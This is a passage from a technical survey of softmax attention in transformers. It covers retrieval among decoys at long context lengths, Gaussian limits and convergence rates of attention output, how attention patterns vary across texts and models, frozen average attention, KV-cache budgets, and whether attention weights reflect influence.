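Their first experiment hid a fact in passages from a novel and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to retrieve it. Each passage also contained several decoys that stated other values in the same phrasing. The model was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was a value from a decoy. The theory predicts a steady decline towards the accuracy without evidence, but accuracy dropped once and then stayed level. Even that drop could be due to chance, because if errors were equally likely at every length, all six would fall in the three longer conditions about 15% of the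 time.

A second experiment kept the length at 300 records and varied the distractors. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the distractors were about unrelated objects. When every record had the same format but named a different character, their accuracy fell to 89% and 97%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, but 35% of all calls to Claude failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 cited the right record even when its answer was wrong, so its few errors do not seem to come from attending to a distractor.

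Gemma-3-4B found a secret code among up to 400 unrelated sentences without error. Its accuracy collapsed when Ghaffari and colleagues replaced some of 50 unrelated sentences with decoys that matched the sentence containing the code except for the number.

| Matching decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
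| Random guess among matching sentences | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

They read this as evidence that confusable distractors matter more than the total number. A simpler explanation is that the question had no answer. If the sentences differ only in the number they give, nothing in the text identifies the true code, and any reader would have to guess. With 15 trials per condition, the measured accuracy is close to what guessing would give.

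The most informative experiment used questions that require two supporting documents. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 66% with 4,000 tokens of context (29 documents), 65% with 32,000, and 57% with 512,000 (about 3,700 documents). Ghaffari and colleagues also tried a gate, a keyword search that passed only the 16 best-matching documents to the model. In the bound, a gate replaces $n$ with a much smaller number but adds the risk of discarding the evidence. Both effects appeared at 512,000 tokens. The gate kept both supporting documents for 79% of questions, and on those questions it raised accuracy from 59% to 71%, but the gain over all questions was only two points. Keeping 192 documents instead of 16 increased the overall gain to seven points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 14.

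These experiments support the idea that removing competitors helps, but they don't test the theorem. None of them measures how far the evidence outscores the distractors, so we can't compute a predicted accuracy to compare with the results. Ghaffari and colleagues say that the gate experiment tests neither the normal distribution nor the $\sqrt{\log n}$ rate.

The model itself can also select the documents. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers three remedies for dilution in very large collections of documents. Two change the softmax: a learned adjustment that takes effect more often in large collections, and Scalable-Softmax, which makes attention sharper. The third uses the model's first 16 layers to score the documents and keeps only the 256 highest-scoring ones for attention in the later layers. If the relevant document is among those 256, the number of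 competitors in the later layers stops growing with the collection, so β no longer has to grow either.

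## What a head outputs when its context is a random sample

The rest of the network receives only the weighted average of a head's value vectors, not the attention weights themselves. If the context is a random sample of tokens, this average converges to a limit as the context grows. For Gaussian tokens, the limit is a linear function of the query. The speed of convergence depends mainly on how strongly the scores favour some tokens over others.

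### The linear limit

Suppose the context contains $n$ token vectors $X_1, \dots, X_n$ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. Combine the query and key matrices into one score matrix, $A = W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_k}$, so that a query token $x$ gives token $j$ the score $X_j \cdot Ax$. With $V$ as the value matrix, the head's output is

$$F_n(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{X_j\cdot Ax}\, V X_j}{\sum_j e^{X_j\cdot Ax}} .$$

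Dividing the numerator and denominator by $n$ turns each into an average over $n$ independent tokens. By the law of large numbers, each average approaches its expected value, so the output approaches the ratio of the two expected values.

We can find that ratio by splitting each token vector into a component $S$ along $Ax$ and a part perpendicular to it. If $Ax$ has length $t$, the token's score is $tS$. Since $S$ is standard normal, $t$ is also the row's score spread $\sigma$. As in the log-normal model, weighting each token by its exponentiated score raises the average score from 0 to $\sigma^2 = t^2$, so the weighted average of $S$ is $t$.

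The part at right angles is independent of the score, so its weighted average stays at zero. The weighted average token is therefore a vector of length $t$ in the direction of $Ax$, which is $Ax$ itself, and the output tends to

$$F(x) = VAx .$$

Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. For example, if $A$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the query $(1, 1)$ gives a weighted average token of $(2, 0.5)$ in a long context. Doubling the query to $(2, 2)$ doubles the average to $(4, 1)$.

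For normally distributed tokens with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Gamma$, the limit is $V(m + \Gamma A x)$. Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, use this formula to follow tokens through a stack of attention layers. Because the formula is linear in $x$, the tokens stay normally distributed, and only their mean and covariance need to be tracked. They call the Gaussian case an oversimplified model of real data. Boursier and Boyer use the limit to study training. Linear attention is much easier to analyse than softmax attention, and they show that results about how it learns linear regression from examples in a prompt carry over to softmax attention when the prompt is long enough.

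In a finite context, the weighted average of the tokens cannot follow the linear formula $Ax$ for every query, because it cannot lie beyond the outermost tokens. In any given direction, the furthest of $n$ normal tokens lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ away. Yang (2026) proves in *Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts* that in long contexts the weighted average follows $Ax$ up to this length and then stops growing. Since the length of $Ax$ is the score spread, the linear formula breaks down at the condensation threshold.

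### How fast the error shrinks

Let $H$ be the strength of the score matrix, meaning the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. Yang shows that the expected squared difference between $F_n(x)$ and $F(x)$, averaged over random contexts and queries, falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$, where

$$\gamma = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\sqrt{1+4/H^2}-1}{2}\right\}.$$

For $H = 1$, $\gamma = (\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.62$, and halving the squared error takes about 3 times as much context. For $H = 2$, $\gamma = (\sqrt2-1)/2 \approx 0.207$, and halving the error takes about 28 times as much ($2^{1/0.207}$). With a plain average of independent tokens, it would take twice as much.

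The cap at 1 applies when $H$ is at most $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. For a fixed query with score spread $\sigma$, the squared error in a long context is proportional to $e^{\sigma^2}/n$, apart from a factor that grows more slowly with $\sigma$, so queries with a larger spread have much larger errors. The quantity $e^{\sigma^2}/n$ is the participation ratio of a row well below the condensation threshold. If $A$ has only one non-zero direction, the spread is $H|g|$ for a standard normal $g$, and the average of $e^{H^2g^2}$ over queries is $1/\sqrt{1-2H^2}$ when $H$ is below $1/\sqrt2$ and infinite otherwise.

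Above that value, rare combinations of a large query and an outlying token dominate the expected error. Measure distances in units of $\sqrt{2\log n}$. A query with a score spread of $b$ units has a probability of about $n^{-b^2/H^2}$, and its softmax denominator is about $n^{1+b^2}$. A token $c$ units out in the direction of $Ax$ has an exponentiated score of $n^{2bc}$, so it takes a large share of the weight once $c = (1+b^2)/(2b)$. The context contains such a token with a probability of about $n^{1-c^2}$. The product of the two probabilities is $n$ to the power

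$$-\left(\frac{b^2}{H^2} + \frac{(1-b^2)^2}{4b^2}\right),$$

and choosing the $b$ that makes it largest gives $n^{-\gamma}$.

$H$ can be much smaller than a head's typical score spread. The average squared spread is the sum of the squared factors by which $A$ stretches its separate directions. A spread of 2, at the low end of the rough estimates for GPT-2 Small, gives $H = 2$ if there is one direction but only $H = 0.25$ if there are 64 equally strong directions. With 64 such directions, the squared error falls as $1/n$, but if the values are independent of the scores, it is still about 70 times that of a plain average.

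Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, earlier studied the error of quantities averaged over all queries, such as the mean output. For Gaussian tokens at $H = 1$, their bound on this error (not its square) falls as $n^{-0.25}$, and the rates they fitted to simulations agreed with it. Yang proves that the expected error eventually falls about as fast as $n^{-0.5}$ or faster. The fitted rates probably agreed with the bound because the simulations used limited context lengths, so exponents fitted this way may not hold for much longer contexts.

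Bohbot and colleagues also sampled tokens from Wikipedia and news text and passed them through the text encoders BigBird and BERT. The error fell more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and generally more slowly where $H$ was larger. Drawing the tokens independently removed the dependence between neighbouring words in the original text.

The slowdown also appeared in a BigBird model trained to sort scientific papers into 11 categories. Its accuracy was 86.4% with full attention and 84.5% when each query attended to 1,101 randomly sampled tokens, about a quarter of the total. Roughly doubling the sample added only 0.7 points.

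### Why averaging over queries can leave noise

That classifier averages the outputs of all positions before choosing a category. Averaging many noisy outputs usually removes noise, but here every output comes from the same value vectors. Yang isolates the effect by giving each token a random value $Z_j$ with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of all scores. The limiting output is then zero, so any nonzero output is noise.

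Let $p_j$ be the average weight that token $j$ receives over all queries. The average output is $\sum_j p_j Z_j$. Because the values are independent, its variance for given scores is

$$\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

The sum $\sum_j p_j^2$ is the probability that two rows pick the same token. If we choose two rows at random, allowing the same row twice, and draw one token from each according to its weights, each draw gives token $j$ with probability $p_j$. Both draws therefore give token $j$ with probability $p_j^2$, and summing over $j$ gives the probability of a match. The participation ratio is the same calculation with both draws from a single row.

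Suppose four queries each put all their weight on one token, so that every output has a variance of 1. The average output has a variance of 1/4 if the four tokens are all different, but still has a variance of 1 if they are all the same.

At any fixed $H$, the chance of a match tends to zero as the context grows. For $H = 2$, the context must be about 7 times as long to halve the expected variance of the average output, and 28 times as long to halve that of a single output. But if attention sharpens quickly enough as the context grows, the chance of a match may not tend to zero.

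### The number of strong score directions

In the extreme case, each query attends only to its highest-scoring token. If $A$ has one non-zero direction, every query ranks the tokens in one order or its reverse. Half the queries attend to the token at one end and half to the token at the other, so two rows match with probability 1/2 however long the context is.

A causal mask lowers the chance that two queries select the same key from 1/2 to 1/4. Two queries point toward the same end half the time. When they do, they select the same key only if the later query's key is at or before the earlier query's position. The chance of that is the earlier position divided by the later one, which averages 1/2 over random pairs.

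With several directions, different queries favour different tokens. Two sharply focused rows are likely to match only if their vectors $Ax$ point along nearly the same line, within an angle of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th direction relative to the strongest, Yang proves that the chance of a match is of order

$$\prod_{k\ge2} \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon_k\sqrt{2\log n}} .$$

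A second direction therefore starts to matter when its relative strength is around $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is 0.27 for 1,024 tokens. The table gives the limits for one direction and simulation results for the other two cases.

| Score directions | Context length | Chance of a match, no mask | Chance of a match, causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Very long | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two, the second about a fifth as strong | 32,768 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
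| Three, equally strong | 2,048 | 0.057 | 0.039 |

Adding directions lowers the chance much more than adding context does. With three equal directions, the chance falls only as $1/\log n$, so increasing the context from 2,048 tokens to a million would roughly halve it.

Extra directions can also make individual outputs noisier, because they lengthen $Ax$ and so sharpen each row. In simulations with 1,024 tokens, no mask and $H = \sqrt{2\log n}$, going from one direction to three raised the variance of individual outputs from 0.16 to 0.43, but the variance of the average output fell from 0.044 to 0.036.

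Trained heads may have only a few strong directions. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) examined one head in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and found that the top five dimensions contributed much more to the scores than they would for Gaussian queries and keys with equal variance in every dimension. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single head and because individual coordinates need not line up with the directions of $A$.

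### A test on stored value vectors

Yang used the same Qwen model to test whether the variance formula could help save memory. Storing value vectors with fewer bits adds errors that act somewhat like random values. Yang stored some vectors at 4 bits per number and the rest at 2, and compared ways of choosing which vectors got 4.

The pooled rule averages the attention a token receives over the last 64 queries and then squares the average, giving $p_j^2$. The alternative squares the attention first and then averages. Its result is larger by the variance of the token's attention across queries, so it gives more weight to tokens that receive occasional spikes. Both rules multiply the result by the measured reduction in storage error from using 4 bits.

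On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the pooled rule got 2,674 of 5,153 words right and the alternative got 2,683. The difference, pooled minus alternative, was −0.17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.27. On Wikipedia text, the pooled rule had slightly lower perplexity than the alternative after 512 tokens and slightly higher after 4,096.

Pooling therefore had no detectable advantage, which is unsurprising because predicting the next word depends on the outputs at particular positions rather than on an average over queries. The pooled rule was 0.52 points better (0.12 to 0.95) than ranking by average attention alone, but that simpler rule ignored storage errors. Adding them to it recovered 18 of the 27 words it had lost. The experiment also doesn't test the Gaussian theory, because the variance formula holds for any attention weights if the storage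 errors are independent with mean zero.

### Finding the nearest tokens

Normally distributed token vectors vary in length, so the highest score can go to a long vector rather than the one closest to the query. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* places the tokens at random on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, so the highest-scoring token is always the one nearest the query. The critical inverse temperature in this model follows from counting the tokens close to the query.

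A token at distance $r$ from the query scores $\beta r^2/2$ less than a perfect match. Tokens within a distance of about $1/\sqrt\beta$ therefore get comparable weights, and those much further away get almost none. The surface of the sphere has $d-1$ dimensions, so the number of tokens within that distance is proportional to

$$n\,\beta^{-(d-1)/2} .$$

This number stays constant as the context grows if β grows as $n^{2/(d-1)}$. The few nearest tokens then share the weight, in proportions that remain random however long the context is. If β grows faster, the nearest token gets all the weight, and if it grows more slowly, attention spreads over more and more tokens.

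For $d = 5$, increasing the context from 1,024 tokens to a million raises the critical β about 31-fold. For $d = 64$, the formula gives a rise of only 24%, but is unlikely to be accurate at these lengths. It relies on some tokens being very close to the query, while in 64 dimensions even the nearest of a million random tokens has a cosine similarity of only about 0.55. If the tokens lie on a lower-dimensional surface, that surface's dimension determines the power.

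Below the critical scale, the head averages over a neighbourhood of the query. If one side of the neighbourhood is more crowded, the average shifts that way. With an identity value matrix and the output rescaled to length 1, the query's representation moves by approximately

$$\frac1\beta \nabla \log \rho(q),$$

where $\rho$ is the density of tokens and the gradient points towards denser regions. Repeating this step gathers representations into clumps, roughly like heat diffusion run backwards.

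This drift is visible only if β is large but grows more slowly than $n^{2/(d+1)}$. Between that rate and the critical one, sampling noise is larger than the drift. For 1,024 tokens and $d = 5$, the two rates correspond to β of about 10 and 32, ignoring constant factors.

### Which results depend on Gaussian tokens

The output approaches a limit for any independent tokens whose distribution has light enough tails, but it is linear in the query because the tokens are Gaussian. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, calculate the limit when the tokens form several Gaussian clusters. If cluster $k$ has centre $m_k$ and holds a fraction $\pi_k$ of the tokens, and all clusters have covariance $\Gamma$, the output tends to

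$$V\Gamma A x + V\sum_k \alpha_k(x)\, m_k, \qquad \alpha_k(x) \propto \pi_k e^{m_k\cdot Ax} .$$

The first term is linear, as before. The second is a softmax over clusters, so the head can still select the part of the context that matches the query.

If the tokens are one-dimensional and form two equally large Gaussian clusters, centred on 2 and −2 and each with variance 1, then with $A = V = 1$ the head outputs $x + 2\tanh(2x)$ for a query $x$. A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance would give $5x$. The two outputs are close for a small query (2.0 and 2.5 at $x = 0.5$), but at $x = 2$ they are 4 and 10.

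This selection matters when the task is to recover a token from a noisy copy, because the best estimate moves the copy towards the cluster it probably came from. Gabet and colleagues prove that for two clusters with centres equally far from the origin, two softmax heads can produce the best possible estimate. Linear attention cannot get arbitrarily close to that estimate, however many layers it has.

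Yang's error rates also require Gaussian tokens, because the rates depend on how often extreme tokens and queries occur. LayerNorm keeps real token vectors bounded, and for bounded independent tokens Bohbot and colleagues prove that the error eventually falls as $1/\sqrt n$. But the constant in their bound grows exponentially with the size of the vectors, so the bound is of little use for contexts of practical length.

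The formula for the variance of the average output holds without a Gaussian assumption if the values are independent of one another and of the scores. The match probability of 1/2 for a single score direction also holds without Gaussian tokens if queries are equally likely to favour either end. The logarithmic decline with several directions does rely on Gaussian tokens. For the tokens on a sphere, the critical scale depends on how many lie close to the query.

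## How attention patterns differ from one text to another

Formulas that assume random, independent tokens cannot predict how much a trained head's attention weights change between real texts, because the tokens in real texts depend on each other. Researchers measure the change by running a model on many texts and comparing each attention row with the head's average row. Some heads stay so close to their average that a fixed table can replace them, while others attend to different positions in every text. Unrelated models attend to much the same words when their attention weights are averaged over a whole text. However, researchers dispute whether these weights measure how much a word influences the output.

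### The average row and the information in the text

Take one head, one query position and $N$ texts, and write $a^{(n)}$ for the attention row in text $n$. The average row is

$$\bar a_j = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} a^{(n)}_j ,$$

and the average rows for all query positions together form the head's average pattern. The average row has at least as much entropy as the individual rows do on average. To find the difference, note that averaging $a^{(n)}_j\log\bar a_j$ over the texts gives $\bar a_j\log\bar a_j$, so that

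$$H(\bar a) - \frac1N\sum_n H\big(a^{(n)}\big) = \frac1N\sum_n\sum_j a^{(n)}_j\log\frac{a^{(n)}_j}{\bar a_j}.$$

The right-hand side is the average KL divergence of the rows from their mean. If we draw one token from each row, it is also the mutual information between the text and the drawn token's position, which is the number of nats by which knowing the text reduces our uncertainty about where the head attends. It is zero only if every text produces the same row.

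If a head always puts all its weight on one token, and that token is equally often at each of 100 positions, every row has zero entropy, but the average row is uniform, with an entropy of $\log 100 = 4.61$ nats. The difference, 4.61 nats, is the information the text carries about where the head attends, and it is the most possible with 100 positions. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the 100 positions in every text has the same average row, but the text carries no information about where it attends.

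The formula also limits how much the rows can differ from their average. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half the information. At 0.02 nats, turning the average row into the actual one means moving at most 10% of the weight, on average.

An estimate from $N$ texts cannot exceed $\log N$ nats, so using few texts gives too low a figure for heads that vary a lot. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 32 texts in its main experiments, which caps it at 3.47 nats. An attention sink also lowers the figure. If the head in the example gave 80% of its weight to the first token and moved the remaining 20% among the 100 positions, the information would fall to $0.2\times4.61 = 0.92$ nats.

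Li and colleagues compared this measure with a simpler one, the squared distance between each row and the average row. The two can give very different results. Suppose one head puts all its weight on token 1 in half the texts and on token 2 in the other half. A second head spreads its weight evenly over the first 50 tokens in half the texts and over the last 50 in the other half. For both heads, the information is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the total variation distance from the average row is 0.5. But the squared distance is 0.5 for the first head and only 0.01 for the second.

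The squared distance worked better for choosing heads whose patterns can be frozen during training, possibly because it is more closely connected to the head's output. If the value vectors are independent of one another and of the weights, the expected squared error from using the average row is proportional to the squared distance. In that case, errors spread over many tokens partly cancel.

### Replacing attention with its average

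If a head's average attention pattern captures what the head does, the model should still work when that average replaces the computed pattern. To test this, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, averaged each head's pattern over a collection of unlabelled texts and used the average for every new text. They did this with two sizes each of the text encoders BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The value vectors still came from the new text, so information still passed between words, but always in the same proportions. These encoders had learned to compute their patterns, unlike the Synthesizer and MixiT networks, whose patterns were fixed throughout training. Hassid and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only a small classifier on top, so the encoders could not adapt to the fixed patterns.

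The experiments used six English tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), detecting paraphrases (MRPC), classifying text as positive or negative (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), labelling names, and labelling parts of speech. Replacing every attention pattern lowered performance by 8% on average relative to the original encoders. Replacing only half, chosen by a learned measure of how much each head depended on its own pattern, made little difference in almost all cases.

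The scores for the smaller RoBERTa model show how much variation is lost in the average. The last row gives the results when the heads contribute nothing.

| Attention pattern | CoLA | MRPC | SST-2 | MNLI | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each text | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average over texts | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| None | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

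The average pattern recovers about 90% of the difference in score between no attention and computed attention for names, but only a quarter for MNLI, even though the MNLI score falls by just 12%. MNLI involves comparing two sentences, which probably requires the model to find matching words, whose positions change from text to text. An 8% drop therefore understates the role of text-specific attention on some tasks, because an encoder without attention already scores well on them.

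Better encoders lost more performance when their attention patterns were made constant. Hassid and colleagues suggest that better use of attention may partly explain why these encoders are better, but this is only a correlation across six encoders from three families. Making the patterns constant also hurt masked-word prediction more than it hurt the six tasks. In the smaller encoders, log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, making perplexity about 2.7 to 4.5 times as high. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, since these encoders had been trained to predict masked words. Log perplexity rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words, but ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting masked words, so its performance had less room to fall.

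Two choices in the experiment favoured constant patterns. Hassid and colleagues moved the special separator token to a fixed position in every input, so that averaging would not blur the attention it receives. The inputs were also short, with a maximum length of 64 to 256 tokens depending on the task.

How much generative models, which predict the next token, rely on attention depends on the layer and the stage of training. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) removed attention from a chosen layer upwards. Removing it from the top 30% of the layers had little effect in some cases, but removing it from lower layers as well did much more damage.

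Li and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model normally for half of its training. They then selected the 25% of heads with the smallest squared distances, replaced their patterns with frozen averages, and continued training. The final perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention, and 0.51% higher for a model with a billion parameters. Choosing heads at random from the same layers nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model, so the squared distance identifies heads that depend less on their text-specific patterns. Frozen patterns drawn at random from distributions fitted to each head's weights or scores did no better than the plain average.

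These models still had half of their training left to adapt, so the small penalties do not show that one can freeze the same heads in a finished model. The selected heads are of some use, since keeping their average patterns gave lower perplexity than deleting them when both versions trained on the same number of tokens. But in a comparison after longer initial training, a different method that deleted the heads with the least effect on the loss gave lower perplexity than freezing did. Small variation across texts shows that a head's weights can be fixed, but it does not show whether the model needs the head.

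Averaging by position can also make a simple rule look complicated. A head that always attends to the most recent comma has a different row of attention weights in every text, because the commas are in different places. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average by vocabulary entry instead. For every pair of entries, such as "October" and "was", they measure the average attention a head gives from one to the other over a large collection of texts. They call the resulting table the head's mean field.

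Early in training, replacing every head with its mean field did not change the loss on real text in Pythia language models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. A difference in loss between the original and altered models appeared at about the same time as induction heads, and then grew. These models seem to use attention at first only to combine words in typical proportions, and to develop responses to the particular text later.

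A head's deviation from its mean field has two parts. One comes from attending to unusual words, and the other from attending to the usual words when earlier layers have given them unusual value vectors. The second part does not show up in the attention weights, which can be typical even when the values are not. Heads with large deviations include many that earlier research had linked to learning from examples in a prompt, and some that track position or content.

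### Which words receive attention across models

Comparing attention between models is difficult because head 3 of layer 5 in one model has no counterpart in another. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, avoid the problem by averaging over query positions and then adding up the results over heads. For one head and a text of $n$ tokens, they define the marginal attention of token $j$ as

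$$m_j = |W_O v_j|\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=j}^{n} a_{ij} .$$

For a given head, $m_j$ is the average attention that token $j$ receives, multiplied by the length of the vector that the head writes when it attends to that token. Summing $m_j$ over all heads and dividing by the total gives each token's share of the model's attention. Summing over all tokens instead gives each head's share.

For example, suppose a model has two heads and the text has three tokens. Head 1 gives the tokens average weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and writes vectors of length 0.1, 1 and 1. Head 2 gives them average weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and writes vectors of length 1, 1 and 3. Multiplying each weight by the matching length gives a marginal attention of 0.08, 0.1 and 0.1 for head 1, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 for head 2. The tokens' shares of the total are therefore 26%, 21% and 53%, and the heads' shares are 15% and 85%.

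If the shares were computed from attention weights alone, the first token would have the largest share, 60%, and both heads would have exactly 50%, since every attention row sums to one. Differences between head shares therefore come entirely from the lengths of the vectors the heads write. A head that attends mostly to a sink with a tiny value vector has a small share.

Maiorca and colleagues computed these shares for 67 open models, ranging from 270 million to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents from 17 kinds of text. The models split text into tokens differently, so Maiorca and colleagues gave each character the share of its token. They then ranked the characters, removed the average effect of position in the document, and correlated the results.

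On average, a model's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66 models on the same document, but only 0.02 with the consensus on a different document. The average correlation between two individual models was 0.76. Ten copies of one Pythia model, trained from different random starting points, each had a correlation of 0.94 with the average of the other nine. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions barely changed its ranking (correlation of 0.97).

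Agreement between models rose slightly when Maiorca and colleagues left out punctuation and spaces, so these do not explain it. Meaning does not fully explain it either. For Pythia models, agreement fell from 0.83 on real text to 0.72 when the words were in random order, and was still 0.60 on random tokens, though the last figure is less certain because the random texts covered fewer characters. Grammatical role was the best single predictor of which words receive attention, but grammar, word frequency, predictability, spelling and position together correlated at only 0.52 with the consensus between models.

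The shared ranking develops during training. In Pythia-410M, agreement with four other trained models stayed near zero until the model predicted text better than a table of word-pair frequencies could. Agreement then rose quickly, and the rise was almost complete by step 8,000 of 143,000. This fits the mean-field experiments on Pythia, in which attention became specific to the text only after an early stage of training.

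Head shares, by contrast, hardly depend on the text but differ between architectures. Maiorca and colleagues grouped each model's heads into ten bands by depth and averaged the shares over documents. Profiles from two halves of the documents correlated at 0.99, while profiles from models with different architectures correlated at only 0.37. In a stricter test without the depth bands, the shares on one document still correlated at 0.95 with the average over the others.

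Models of different families with the same architecture agreed at 0.82, so Maiorca and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they describe the profile as private to each model. The comparison also used an average value length for each layer instead of a separate length for each head. The lengths of the heads' actual outputs gave similar results, with agreement of 0.99 between halves and 0.44 between architectures.

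### From head shares to cache budgets

Stable head shares suggest a way to save memory. A method that discards stored keys and values must decide how many tokens each head keeps and which ones. If the number for each head hardly depends on the text, the method can set it once per model and choose only the tokens for each text. Maiorca and colleagues set the numbers using 200 documents and chose the tokens with Expected Attention, a method from Devoto and colleagues.

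They used a variant of the head shares defined above. They had the model repeat each document and recorded the largest attention, weighted by value length, that each stored token received during the repetition. A head's budget depends on how many of its tokens rank among the most important in the whole model. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on the Ruler benchmark with about 4,000 tokens of context. With the full cache, the model scored 95.4.

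| How each head's budget is set | A quarter kept | An eighth kept | A sixteenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each layer, for every text | 88.4 | 72.8 | 46.5 |
| Once, from attention while repeating documents | 95.0 | 91.8 | 73.3 |
| Once, from attention while reading documents | 61.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 |

The fixed budget outperformed the text-specific one on all five models tested. On Llama-3.1-8B with an eighth of the cache, it scored 92.3, compared with 45.3 for the text-specific budget. Computing the fixed budget took 34 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. At the strongest compression, KVzip, a method that makes the model process every new document twice, still outperformed the fixed budget in most comparisons.

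The last row of the table uses almost the same method, but calculates each head's share from the attention that tokens receive while the model first reads a document. These shares are also stable across documents, with a correlation of at least 0.94 between one document and the rest. Yet the resulting budget performs far worse than budgets set separately for each text. An average can therefore be stable and still be the wrong quantity for setting budgets, because the heads with the largest shares during reading are not the ones that need long memories later.

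### The same head after retraining

The averages above are for a fixed trained model. If the same architecture is trained again from different random parameters, its heads may divide the model's functions differently. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their small GPT-style models and five copies of each GPT-2 Small configuration. They measured the similarity of two heads as the cosine similarity between their attention patterns on the same prompt, averaged over 100 prompts. For each head in one copy, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged these similarities over the other copies.

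In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable in deeper models, and their heads differed most from one another. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, made the heads of deeper models more similar across copies and barely changed perplexity.

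A similarity of 0.70 indicates less agreement than it appears to. On a prompt of ten tokens, a head that attends evenly to all visible tokens and a head that attends only to the previous token have little in common, but their cosine similarity is 0.54. One reason is that the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same for every head. On a prompt of 50 tokens, the similarity of the same two heads is only 0.30. Part of the fall in stability that Bali and colleagues found on longer prompts may therefore come from the measure. Picking the best match among eight heads also raises the figures.

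The vectors passed between layers were much more stable than the heads. This comparison is loose because the vectors were compared using a different measure, which ignores rotations. Still, the result agrees with the high correlation of token shares between retrained Pythia models. Different copies apparently collect information from similar words, but the role of each head varies between copies. Conclusions about a particular head may therefore not apply to a retrained copy, especially in the middle layers.

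Within a training run, the same heads tend to remain the least variable. In Li and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model, 30 or 31 of the 36 heads selected as least variable a quarter of the way through training were still selected at the midpoint.

Heads in the same model also differ in how many kinds of attention pattern they produce. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) ran three StarCoder2 models on Java code and automatically grouped similar patterns, using about 110,000 inputs of 256 tokens for each head. For most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model, the patterns fell into only a few groups. The 7-billion-parameter model had many more heads with varied patterns, especially in later layers, while the 15-billion-parameter model had fewer such heads than the 7-billion one.

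A head whose patterns fall into few groups can still have attention rows that vary between texts, because the method groups patterns by shape, even if their lines are in different places. A head that always attends to matching earlier code could therefore form one group while attending to different positions in every file. The method separates variation in the kind of pattern a head produces from variation in where the weight goes, whereas the information formula measures only the latter. In a control with random tokens, the heads produced few recognisable structures, and the square blocks common on real code disappeared, so those blocks depend on the text and are not a default of the heads.

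Sink heads are the simplest case of attention that does not depend on the text. Sok and colleagues describe what these heads add to the token vectors as nearly invariant, but do not quantify how much it varies.

### Do attention weights measure influence?

A word can receive a large attention weight and hardly affect the output if its value vector is short, as with many attention sinks. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to analyses based on weights alone. In BERT, the separator token receives very large weights, and earlier researchers had suggested that heads attend to it when nothing in the text is relevant to them. Kobayashi and colleagues found support for this suggestion. The token's vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little to the output.

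For ordinary words, the correlation between vector lengths and attention weights is only −0.06, so the lengths do not systematically cancel the weights. BERT's vectors are shorter for common words, but its weights are almost unrelated to word frequency, so analyzing the weights alone would not reveal that BERT discounts common words.

Even with the lengths included, different attention rows can produce the same output, as in the earlier example with values of 1, −1 and 0. This happens whenever a row has many more tokens than its value vectors have dimensions. With 1,000 tokens and 64 dimensions, there are at least 935 independent ways to shift the weights slightly without changing the output. Maiorca and colleagues cite *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner and colleagues, 2020) for the result that attention weights are not identifiable when treated as free parameters. In a trained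 model, the queries and keys determine the row, but we can't work out which row produced an output from the output alone.

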